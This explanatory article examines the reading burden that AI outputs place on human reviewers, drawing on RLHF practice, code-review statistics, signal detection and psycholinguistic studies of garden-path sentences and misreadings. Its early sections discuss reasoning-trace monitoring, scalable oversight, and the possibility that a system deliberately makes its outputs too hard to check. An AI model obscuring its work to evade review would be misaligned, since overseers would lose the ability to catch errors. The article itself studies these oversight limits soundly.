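# Human reading difficulty in the oversight of AI systems

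## What human reviewers of AI outputs have to read and check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people inspect what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, including answers, code, plans, arguments, and often a written record of the steps leading to an answer. Much of oversight is therefore reading. A *reviewer* reads an AI output to accept, reject or correct it, and how well reviewers do this depends partly on how hard the output is to read.

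### Where people still read

Some reviewers rate answers to help train a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made today's assistants possible, turns their judgements into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to make InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers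 of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When ranking answers, contractors could take correctness into account only as far as they could recognise it.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and the grader is less often a person. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, an AI usually does the evaluating when developers reward a model for following a written specification. Lambert reproduces a scoring sheet for an AI grader, and the last of its ten items is consistent style and format "to enhance readability and comprehension". So some models are already trained partly on an AI's estimate of what people find readable.

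The volume of machine-written code has grown very quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work. An automated reviewer also reads every proposed change. When the company ran it on old changes, it flagged about a third of the bugs that had led to earlier failures of claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

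Human review also shows signs of strain outside the big laboratories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI involvement, much as in early 2024. For accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation, the rate fell from about half to below 30%, though only to about 40% in a fixed panel of active projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a clean change needs few of them, and much AI use leaves no trace in the record. Still, these figures are consistent with the paper's argument that the volume of output will overwhelm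 human oversight well before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

People also read after something has gone wrong. To find out what a system did and why, an investigator reads logs, code and, for many current models, a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer (also called its chain of thought). Pachocki describes monitoring these traces as OpenAI's main bet for finding out how its models behave outside the situations covered in training, and reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now do some of this investigating. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. An engineer in that position has to judge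 Claude's account of the cause, and may never read the raw evidence.

Judging arguments is a newer kind of reading, and so far mostly an experimental one. It is part of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Many of these methods assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person decides between them, so the person assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Other proposals split a hard task into parts that people can evaluate, then combine those judgements to evaluate the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers these alongside simpler measures, such as training the judges better or requiring an AI agent to point reviewers to its important decisions, and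 finds it unclear whether the elaborate proposals work on hard research tasks. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes a potential "dependency trap", in which people most want AI help where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but need that same judgement to know whether the help is any good.

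### Readable, legible, checkable, faithful

Four properties of an output matter to a reviewer, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

*Readability* is how easily a person can understand a text. Simple formulas estimate it, but *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) says these scores are often an insufficient proxy for comprehension and uses them only to flag text for a human to look at.

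*Legibility* is how well a given reader can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones in a given time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured it by how accurately people under time pressure judged mathematical solutions. On this definition, legibility depends on the reader and the time available, so a solution that is legible to a mathematician with an hour may not be legible to a contractor with a minute.

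*Checkability* is the formal counterpart of legibility. It means that a checker, which may be a program, accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, even those designed to convince. *Faithfulness* is a separate property: whether the stated reasoning reflects how the system reached its answer.

In a school problem, a driver covers 120 kilometres, the first half of the distance at 40 kilometres per hour and the second half at 60. The first half takes an hour and a half and the second takes an hour, so the trip takes two and a half hours. A solution that gives the average speed as 50 kilometres per hour, and the time as 2 hours and 24 minutes, is wrong, even though its wording is simple and its final division is correct. Such a solution is readable, but it is not legible to a reader who fails to question the average, and nothing in the wording signals the error.

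A formal proof can be hard to read but easy to check. Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests every inference in a proof against fixed logical rules. Few people may be able to follow a long Lean proof, but the program can accept or reject it without anyone understanding it. Ordinary code is an intermediate case. Anthropic expects good code to work and to be clear enough for another engineer to understand and build on, and the company's staff found Claude's progress on the first criterion easier to establish. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse overall than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, but these were opinions, and the staff did not all agree.

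Suppose a model gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24 and explains that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408. Suppose also that the model had memorized the product from its training data and wrote the explanation afterwards. The explanation is readable, and it is legible because anyone can use it to confirm the answer, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

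Whether a reviewer needs to know how a model reached its output depends on the reviewer's job. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from attempts to explain a model's reasoning, and say that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, but not for an investigator asking why a system deleted a database, who needs to know what led to the deletion.

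### Two ways for a reviewer to err

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The *false acceptance rate*, which papers often call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge correct. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to this rate.

A reviewer who approves everything can score higher on accuracy than one who checks carefully. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is 90% accurate, but the review is worthless because it accepts every wrong output, a false acceptance rate of 100%. A more careful reviewer who rejects eight of the ten wrong outputs, along with 12 of the 90 right ones, is only 86% accurate. The accuracy of approving everything rises as errors become rarer.

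Counting only the errors that a reviewer catches is no better, because someone who rejects everything then gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of people who work with AI, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. It borrows its measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches and FA the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then

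d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve. The careful colleague has H = 0.80 and FA = 0.13, which gives a d′ of about 1.95 and a c of about 0.13. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell right from wrong, and a positive c means a lean towards accepting. A warning that errors are common might lower a reviewer's c, so that they reject more of everything, and leave d′ where it was.

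How readily a reviewer should approve an output depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose nine outputs in ten are right, approving a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a right one, and correct verdicts bring no extra reward. The reviewer should then object only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If approving a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that factor falls to one. A habit of approval that makes sense for restaurant recommendations is therefore a bad one for changes to a hospital's software, even if errors are equally rare in both.

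Other factors push reviewers towards accepting an output, regardless of how much effort checking it would take. *Confirmation bias* suggests that even well-trained judges may presume a model is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Reviewers may also miss the clue that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) attributes such failures to badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training.

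### How much a person can read

Time is the easiest of these limits to quantify. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. The paper is a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants, most of them university students. At the average speed, a reviewer can read about 14,280 words in an hour, going over each word once.

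| Length of output | At 175 words per minute | At 238 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 5.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10,000 words | 57 minutes | 42 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100,000 words | 9.5 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.6 hours |

These times are for reading, and checking is probably slower. Brysbaert included studies of people reading for comprehension or fun and excluded studies of proofreading or studying for facts. He also describes some older tests that are closer to a reviewer's task, in which students read short paragraphs and marked the one word in each that did not fit. They read very easy paragraphs at about 309 words per minute. With college-level text, the rate was 212 words per minute on one test, while on another it was 154 for students in 1928 and 130 for students in 1978. At 130 words per minute, a thousand words take nearly eight minutes. None of these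 figures covers code, and the error in that last test was one odd word in a paragraph of about fifty words, which is much easier to find than a false step in a long argument.

Human reading speed will not rise much, but the amount and difficulty of AI-written text can. Can AI outputs become too hard for people to check, either as a side effect of training or because a system makes them so on purpose? And should developers refuse to reward or accept an output that a reviewer cannot follow? The second question is hard because a model may lose some accuracy when it has to write for its checkers, and because readable outputs don't always help the reviewer. As with the driver's 120 kilometres, a reader can accept a mistake in an easy sentence as readily as a fact.

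## Why some sentences are harder to process than others

At 238 words per minute, a reader spends about a quarter of a second on each word on average, but lingers on some words and sometimes goes back to reread. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use these delays to measure *processing load*, the mental effort that a word or sentence demands. Two ideas explain much of what they have found: a word is hard when the reader did not expect it or has to connect it with something much earlier in the sentence.

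### Unexpected words

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, put a number on expectation. The paper, which won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026, is the origin of surprisal theory. The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

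Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word that was certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. According to the theory, each bit adds the same amount of reading time. In a sentence that begins "The surgeon washed her", the next word might be "hands", with a probability of one half and a surprisal of 1 bit, or "bicycle", with a probability of 1 in 8,192 and a surprisal of 13 bits. At two milliseconds per bit, a rate that experiments with one language model roughly support, "bicycle" should take 24 milliseconds longer to read than "hands", ignoring the difference in length.

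Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave a reason for using the logarithm. Partway through a sentence, a reader has some idea of how the whole sentence might be built, and considers some structures more likely than others. Each new word rules some of them out. Levy measured the resulting change of belief by its relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and proved that it equals the word's surprisal:

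Σ P_after(T) · log [P_after(T) / P_before(T)] = −log P(w)

T stands for a possible structure of the whole sentence, including its words, and the sum is over the structures still possible after the word w. When the reader reaches w, each of these structures becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/P(w), which is the ratio inside the logarithm. Since their new probabilities add up to one, the sum is log 1/P(w), which is the surprisal. If w had a probability of one eighth, for example, each remaining structure becomes eight times as probable, and the change of belief is three bits. So a reader who keeps revising an analysis of the sentence doesn't need to work out predictions separately.

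If surprisal theory is right, the structure of a sentence affects its difficulty only through the probabilities of its words. Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" for this reason. Two models of grammar that assign every word the same probability must therefore predict the same reading times, even if they differ in other ways. The theory is easy to test because anything that estimates the probability of the next word can stand in for the reader's expectations. Language models produce such estimates, and on ordinary prose their surprisal correlates well with how long people take to read each word.

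### Words that are far apart

The best-known account based on memory is dependency locality theory, which Edward Gibson set out in 1998 and 2000. To understand a verb, a reader has to link it to its subject and often to an object. In Gibson's theory, a link is harder to make when the sentence has introduced more new people, things and events between the two words. Each word the reader is still waiting for, such as the verb that a subject requires, also adds to the difficulty.

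Both costs are high in a centre-embedded sentence, which has one clause in the middle of another:

*The report that the auditor who the bank hired wrote disappeared.*

All eleven words are common, but most people need several attempts to understand the sentence. The three verbs come together at the end, and the reader has to match each one with its nouns earlier in the sentence.

| Verb | Partner | New people, things and events in between | Count |
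|---|---|---|---|
| hired | bank (subject) | none | 0 |
| hired | auditor (object) | bank | 1 |
| wrote | auditor (subject) | bank, hired | 2 |
| wrote | report (object) | auditor, bank, hired | 3 |
| disappeared | report (subject) | auditor, bank, hired, wrote | 4 |

The total is 10. (This is a simplified count, since Gibson's also includes a cost for introducing each new noun or verb.) The same eleven words can give the same facts in another order:

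*The bank hired the auditor who wrote the report that disappeared.*

In the rearranged version, every verb is next to its partners and the total is zero. The reader never waits for more than one verb, whereas a reader of the centre-embedded version who has reached "bank" is waiting for three.

The two accounts can predict difficulty at different points in a sentence. For example, "the bus driver that the kids followed" is harder to read than "the bus driver that followed the kids". Surprisal theory places the difficulty at "the kids", because a verb is more likely than another noun phrase after "that". By the time the reader reaches "followed", they have good reason to expect a verb. Dependency locality places the difficulty at "followed", which the reader has to connect to "the bus driver" across "the kids". Levy (2013) reviewed both approaches, found considerable evidence for each, and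 left some of their conflicts unresolved.

Some researchers combine memory and prediction in one account. In lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed in 2020, readers predict the next word from an imperfect memory of the sentence so far. When a verb is far from its subject, readers may have partly forgotten the subject, which makes the verb less expected and so harder to process.

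### A garden path, word by word

A *garden path sentence* leads the reader to an analysis that a later word shows to be wrong. The most famous example, from a 1970 paper by Thomas Bever, is "The horse raced past the barn fell". It is grammatical and means that a horse fell after someone had raced it past the barn. Hale analyzed the sentence using a tiny grammar with rule probabilities estimated from 500 sentences of newspaper text.

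| Word | What a reader is likely to make of it | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | A noun is coming. | 0 |
| horse | The sentence is about a horse. | 1.0 |
| raced | The horse ran. (It could also mean "that someone raced".) | 0.2 |
| past | It ran past something. | 0.1 |
| the | Another noun is coming. | 0 |
| barn | The sentence seems complete. | 1.0 |
| fell | Something fell, and only the horse can be the subject, so "raced past the barn" must say which horse. | 5.9 |

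The nouns have a surprisal of exactly one bit because "horse" and "barn" are the only two nouns in the grammar. The surprisal of 5.9 bits at "fell" means that the word had about a one in 60 chance of coming next. Before "fell", almost all the probability was on the analysis in which the horse did the racing, and "fell" rules out that analysis.

In Hale's explanation, the reader holds all the possible analyses at once, with different weights, and has no separate step of going back to repair the sentence. "Fell" is hard in the same way as any other improbable word. Many psycholinguists believe instead that readers commit to one analysis, or a few, and have to rebuild the sentence when those fail, which is called *reanalysis*. Both explanations predict that readers will slow down at "fell", but surprisal theory also predicts by how much, so the size of the slowdown might help decide between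 them.

### How much people slow down

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) reports reading times from 2,000 native speakers of English, who each read 92 sentences on a screen. Dashes hid the words, and each key press uncovered the next word and hid the previous one. The time between key presses served as the reading time. Forty of the sentences were ordinary sentences from published texts, and the other 52 contained difficult constructions or were matched controls. Each difficult construction came in 18 or 24 versions with different words, and between 220 and 440 people read each sentence.

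The control for "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" was "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". The words "who was" rule out the wrong interpretation early, so any extra time readers spend around "remained" in the shorter sentence comes from having been misled. Delays in this kind of reading often appear one word late, and for the garden-path sentences they were largest on the word after "remained".

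| Sentence | First reading | Correct reading | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl gave the lamb food | The girl to whom someone fed the lamb stayed calm | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The lamb stayed calm when the girl attacked | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found a lamb | The girl found that the lamb stayed calm | 64 ms |

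The researchers then tested how much of this slowdown surprisal could explain. They computed surprisal with two language models, one of them the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. If surprisal theory is right, the same rate should hold in the difficult sentences. For the "fed the lamb" type, GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds, but readers slowed by 202. It also predicted about the same difficulty for all three types, although some were much harder for people than others.

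Later papers often give the rate as roughly two milliseconds per bit of GPT-2 surprisal. This matches the estimates from the ordinary sentences if only the first two words are counted. One extra bit added 1.12 milliseconds to the word itself and another 1.12 to the next word, or 2.24 in all. It also added 0.58 and 0.24 milliseconds to the two words after that, so the total delay was about three milliseconds per bit. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, use the two-millisecond rate to show how far surprisal underpredicts the delay in misleading sentences. Over the three words starting at "remained", GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher in the misleading sentences than in their controls. That predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, but people took more than 300 milliseconds longer. At three milliseconds per bit, the predicted delay is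 still only 12 milliseconds.

Grammatical errors slowed people down less than the two harder garden paths did. When a verb disagreed with its subject, as in "the doctors stops working", the delay was 57 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may attribute such a mismatch to a typing error or a slip of their own memory. Because a correct sentence can delay a reader longer than an incorrect one, a reviewer can't treat a feeling of difficulty as a sign that something is wrong. Readers also often keep their false first reading of a garden path despite the delay.

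Key presses are a crude measure because people can't look back at earlier words. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed the same sentences whole to 368 people and tracked their eyes. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of many designs and sizes. When readers moved straight on from the word that exposed the false reading, the three garden path types slowed them by 17 milliseconds on average, close to the 12 predicted from GPT-2's surprisal estimates. The predictions were far too low for rereading. Readers were 92% more likely to look back from that word than from the same word in the control sentence, while the largest increase any model predicted was 8%. When they looked back from the following word, they took 584 milliseconds longer to get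 past it than in the controls, compared with a largest prediction of 29 milliseconds.

Surprisal from the models that the researchers examined in detail cannot explain the eye-tracking data, even if the relation between surprisal and reading time is a curve and very improbable words take far longer to read than a fixed rate per bit suggests. The researchers matched words in garden path sentences with words in ordinary sentences to which GPT-2 gave a similar surprisal. Between 12 and 15 bits, readers who looked back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the word in an ordinary sentence and about 1,840 in a garden path sentence. No rule that turns surprisal into time, straight or curved, can predict both times from the same surprisal. Better language models, with more parameters and more training data, predicted smaller garden path effects and so matched human reading less well. Models with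 a deliberately imperfect memory, built on the lossy-context idea, were no better than the others.

The two methods gave different results for the sentences about the bus driver and the kids. With key presses, the delay appeared at "followed", where dependency locality predicts it, though it could have carried over from "kids". With eye-tracking, people looked back about twice as often at "the", two and a half times as often at "kids", and slightly less often at "followed". That timing fits an explanation based on expectation, though the models again predicted much less looking back than actually occurred. Memory may still matter, but this pair of sentences doesn't isolate its effect.

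### Is the theory wrong, or the model?

The shortfall may mean that surprisal is the wrong measure of difficulty, or that it is the right measure with the wrong probabilities, because people and language models expect different words. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) took the second view in an early attempt to defend the theory, *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*. They suspected that language models give too little weight to grammar. A rare noun in an ordinary position and a common verb in a strange position can be equally improbable, but only the verb forces the reader to rethink the sentence. They trained models to predict the grammatical role of the next word as well as the word itself, and used the two kinds of surprisal as separate predictors of reading time. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still about ten times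 too small.

Three papers in 2026 took the question further, and they reached different answers.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested whether language models are hard to mislead because they keep too many analyses open. A reader who has settled on the girl feeding the lamb cannot fit "remained" into the sentence, but a model that also gives some weight to the correct analysis will assign the word a higher probability. The researchers used models that build explicit sentence structures, and varied the limit on how many the models kept at each word from 1 to 1,000. With fewer structures, the predicted slowdown grew, and it was largest at a limit somewhere between 2 and 10, but it was still far below the human slowdown. (With a limit of 1, the models analysed even the control sentences badly.) The researchers then removed every correct analysis by hand, so that only the false reading was left when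 "remained" arrived. The predicted slowdown was still too small, because the models didn't give the word a low enough probability. They conclude that explaining the full effect probably requires a further mechanism, such as reanalysis.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, asked whether any language model's surprisal could predict how much garden path sentences slow readers down. They trained GPT-2 further on garden path sentences to make its surprisal match the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. They then tested it on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 captured 7%, 15% and 19% of the slowdown for the "fed", "attacked" and "found" types. Afterwards it captured 73%, 73% and 83%, and its predicted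 slowdowns for the three types were in the same order as people's. A model trained on "fed" sentences alone also improved on the other two types, so what it learned was not entirely specific to one construction.

The adjusted models also predicted reading times on ordinary prose better than before. They became somewhat worse at predicting text, as expected after training that mostly raised surprisal, and slightly less accurate on a grammar test. The researchers also tried the method on clauses like "that the senator attacked", where many psycholinguists attribute the extra time at the verb to memory. The best model captured only 22% of the human effect on these clauses, and the training mostly worsened predictions of reading times on ordinary prose. This suggests that the method can't make surprisal account for every kind of delay.

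In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) dropped the bottleneck that Levy had described. Hale had himself proposed surprisal theory in 2001. They measured how far a new word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure, regardless of how predictable the word is. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" end in words of very different surprisal, but their structure is the same, so neither ending should make the reader revise those beliefs much, whereas "remained" requires a great deal of revision. Of the measures they tested, only this one ranked the three garden path types by difficulty in the same order as human readers. It still predicted too small a slowdown, and it could not predict which sentences of a given type would be harder than others.

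The papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Yoshida and colleagues showed that some set of word probabilities would explain most of the slowdown, which weakens any argument that surprisal cannot explain it because every model so far has failed. But they found those probabilities by fitting them to human delays. As they point out, if researchers may adjust a model freely until it fits, it is hard to say what evidence could count against surprisal theory. They suggest restricting the models, for instance to the kind and amount of text that a person might read. Their tests also used only key-press times, so they don't show whether an adjusted model would predict how often people look back. For now, reanalysis is the most natural explanation for the rereading, but nobody has yet turned it into a model that predicts the full slowdown.

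The outcome of this argument matters little for estimating how hard an AI output is to read. A language model's surprisal takes little compute to calculate, and for ordinary prose it's a reasonable guide to where readers will slow down. When a sentence misleads people about its structure, surprisal from a model that hasn't been adapted to human readers may greatly underestimate the difficulty, and a more capable model may be a worse guide than a small one. This evidence comes from English sentences that researchers designed to mislead, which are rare in normal writing. The largest model in the eye-tracking study had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. The studies also used the probabilities that models assign to words, so they don't show how well an AI grader would judge a passage's clarity if asked directly.

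### Contracts

Contracts are a better test of how difficult sentences affect people outside the laboratory, because people have to read and act on them. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) examines why contracts are so hard to read. The law may involve technical ideas that outsiders don't know, or the sentences may be badly built.

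"Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language" (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, in a corpus of about ten million words. Contracts had much higher rates of rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses, which are clauses placed in the middle of another clause. An invented example is "Any tenant, which term includes any guarantor who has signed the form in Schedule 2, shall pay the late fee". Thirteen words separate "tenant" from the verb. A drafter could put the definition in its own sentence and write "Any tenant shall pay the late fee" without changing who owes what.

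In two experiments with 184 participants in total, people read contract excerpts with these features and versions with the same content but without them. Even experienced readers understood and remembered less of the excerpts with the features. Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall more than the other features did. This fits the memory account well, since readers have to remember a subject while they read the clause that interrupts its sentence. The results are also evidence against the idea that legal concepts are the main obstacle, because the plainer versions expressed the same concepts.

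*Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports a similar test of more than a hundred lawyers. Although lawyers read such sentences every day, they too understood and remembered less when a passage was in legalese than when it was in plain language. Hiring experts to oversee AI systems may therefore not remove the difficulty caused by badly built sentences. Neither study tested whether readers could find mistakes, so the results show that reviewers understand and remember less of convoluted text, but not how many more errors they would miss.

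In a second experiment, lawyers compared whole contracts in the two styles. They rated the plain ones as better written, just as enforceable, and more likely to get a client's signature. A preference for the harder style therefore can't be why lawyers use it.

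## Misreadings that readers do not notice

A reader can finish a sentence, feel that it made sense, and come away with the wrong meaning. These misreadings are a particular problem for reviewers because nothing prompts them to reread. By contrast, people who struggle with a convoluted contract usually know that they are struggling, so they can slow down or ask for help.

### Good enough to read on

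Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, argued that people often build a rough meaning that is good enough for them to keep reading, without checking it against every word. This is known as *shallow processing*. Most earlier theories of comprehension assumed that readers work out the complete structure of a sentence and derive its meaning from that.

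One example is "The dog was bitten by the man", which many people take to mean that the dog bit the man. The first noun in an English sentence usually names whoever is acting, and dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. Both patterns lead readers to the same wrong interpretation, and only the grammar of the sentence contradicts it.

*Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviewed two decades of tests of the idea. Of 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, only 21 directly tested its claims on healthy adults, and their results were mixed. In one experiment that supports the idea, people read about an old man who headed for the bank but had a long way to swim. Only the last word shows that "bank" means the side of a river. Readers updated their understanding of "bank" reliably when they also had to judge whether another word was related to the sentence, but inconsistently when they read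 only for comprehension. This suggests that how deeply people read depends partly on what they have to do with the text.

The evidence that readers leave ambiguities unresolved is weaker. People read "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated" faster than similar sentences in which "himself" or "herself" makes clear who did the scratching, which suggests that they don't decide who it was. But a later analysis of the same data concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave such questions open, and that this can't explain most of their wrong answers.

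### First readings that persist

Readers slow down at the word that overturns their first reading of a garden path sentence. This suggests that they have noticed a problem, but it doesn't show that they have fixed it. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues tested whether they do by asking people what they thought the sentence meant (*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, 2001).

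Students at Michigan State University read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", then answered a yes-or-no question and rated their confidence. When asked whether the steak fell to the floor, 85% correctly said yes, so most had found the right subject for "fell". But 73% also said yes when asked whether Harry chewed the steak, though the sentence doesn't say what he chewed. Many readers seem to have understood that the steak fell without giving up their first reading, that Harry chewed it.

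Readers could also have reached the same answer by a sensible guess, since a man who is chewing near a steak may well be chewing the steak. About half of them said yes even when the steak came first in the sentence and there was no garden path. To rule out such guesses, the researchers used verbs such as "dress" and "bathe". "Anna dressed" can only mean that Anna dressed herself, so readers have no good reason to guess that she dressed someone else. In the final experiment, 16 students read sentences with both kinds of verb, with and without a comma that prevents the false reading.

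| Sentence | Question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed. | Did Anna dress the baby? | 57% |
| While Anna dressed, the baby spit up on the bed. | Did Anna dress the baby? | 12% |
| While Susan wrote the letter fell off the table. | Did Susan write the letter? | 72% |
| While Susan wrote, the letter fell off the table. | Did Susan write the letter? | 42% |

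(The table leaves out a short description, such as "that was small and cute", that followed "baby" or "letter" in the experiment. The percentages are averages over all sentences of each type.) With verbs like "dress", leaving out the comma made wrong answers about five times as common. Readers were also no less confident when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average confidence after these sentences was 3.14 for wrong answers and 3.12 for right ones.

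In an earlier experiment with 36 students, readers were more likely to keep a false reading when it was plausible and when they had held it longer. After reading "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", 29% said that Bill hunted the deer. The figure fell to 11% when the deer "paced in the zoo", about the same as in sentences with no garden path. Describing the deer as "brown and graceful" before the second verb raised the figures to 44% for the woods and 31% for the zoo.

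These numbers probably overstate how often a careful reviewer would make the same mistake. The groups were small, the sentences were deliberately misleading, and participants were told not to reread, which readers often do when they realize they have misread a sentence. But slowing down may not be enough to prevent the mistake. In a later experiment that Frances describes, people spent no longer on the critical words before answering correctly than before answering wrongly.

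Researchers disagree about why the first reading persists. Christianson and his colleagues thought that readers stop repairing the sentence too early. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* attributes to more recent research the view that readers do repair the structure but fail to suppress the meaning they had already built. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) studied the question with eye tracking. In a Czech study that Frances reviews, garden path sentences also led to more wrong answers about meanings that no reading of the sentence would support. Some of the errors may therefore come from general confusion, which complicates both accounts.

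Ordinary comprehension questions may not reveal these misreadings. Christianson and colleagues point out that readers of the sentence about Harry would probably answer correctly if asked whether the steak was juicy. Similarly, a reviewer who can summarize an output correctly may still have misunderstood one of its claims.

### The wrong name in the right place

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this *Moses illusion* in 1981. Although they warned people that some questions might be faulty, those who knew the relevant facts still made this kind of mistake 52% of the time.

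Readers miss the switch only when the substitute is similar to the original. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, and people overlook the switch between them. When Erickson and Mattson used Richard Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared. Readers evidently do take in the name, but they check whether it fits the subject, not whether it is the right one. Burial also fits the subject of a plane crash, which would explain why readers often miss the mistake in another sentence that Christianson and colleagues cite, in which officials have to decide "where to bury the survivors".

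Readers are also more likely to miss a wrong word when the sentence draws attention elsewhere. The Moses question draws attention to the number of animals and presupposes that Moses was on the Ark. Errors fell to about 27% when Erickson and Mattson put Moses first, by having people judge the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) reports a similar pattern among people who read a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed. They retained more detail of a word's meaning when the text had drawn attention to it. Focus may also affect how readers process grammar. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* reports that when a mismatch between singular and plural fell outside the focus of the sentence, recordings of brain activity did not show one of the usual responses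 to a grammatical error.

If reviewers read the same way, they are most likely to miss an error in the part of a sentence that sounds like background. Suppose a model's report contains the sentence "The rollback took four hours because the migration had deleted the backups". A reviewer interested in the delay may check whether the rollback took four hours without checking whether the migration deleted the backups.

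Expertise reduces these misreadings but does not eliminate them. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017), graduate students in biology and history answered questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined and they had almost certainly seen them. They also sometimes repeated the errors later, though less often in their own field. A reviewer who overlooks a false statement may therefore end up believing it.

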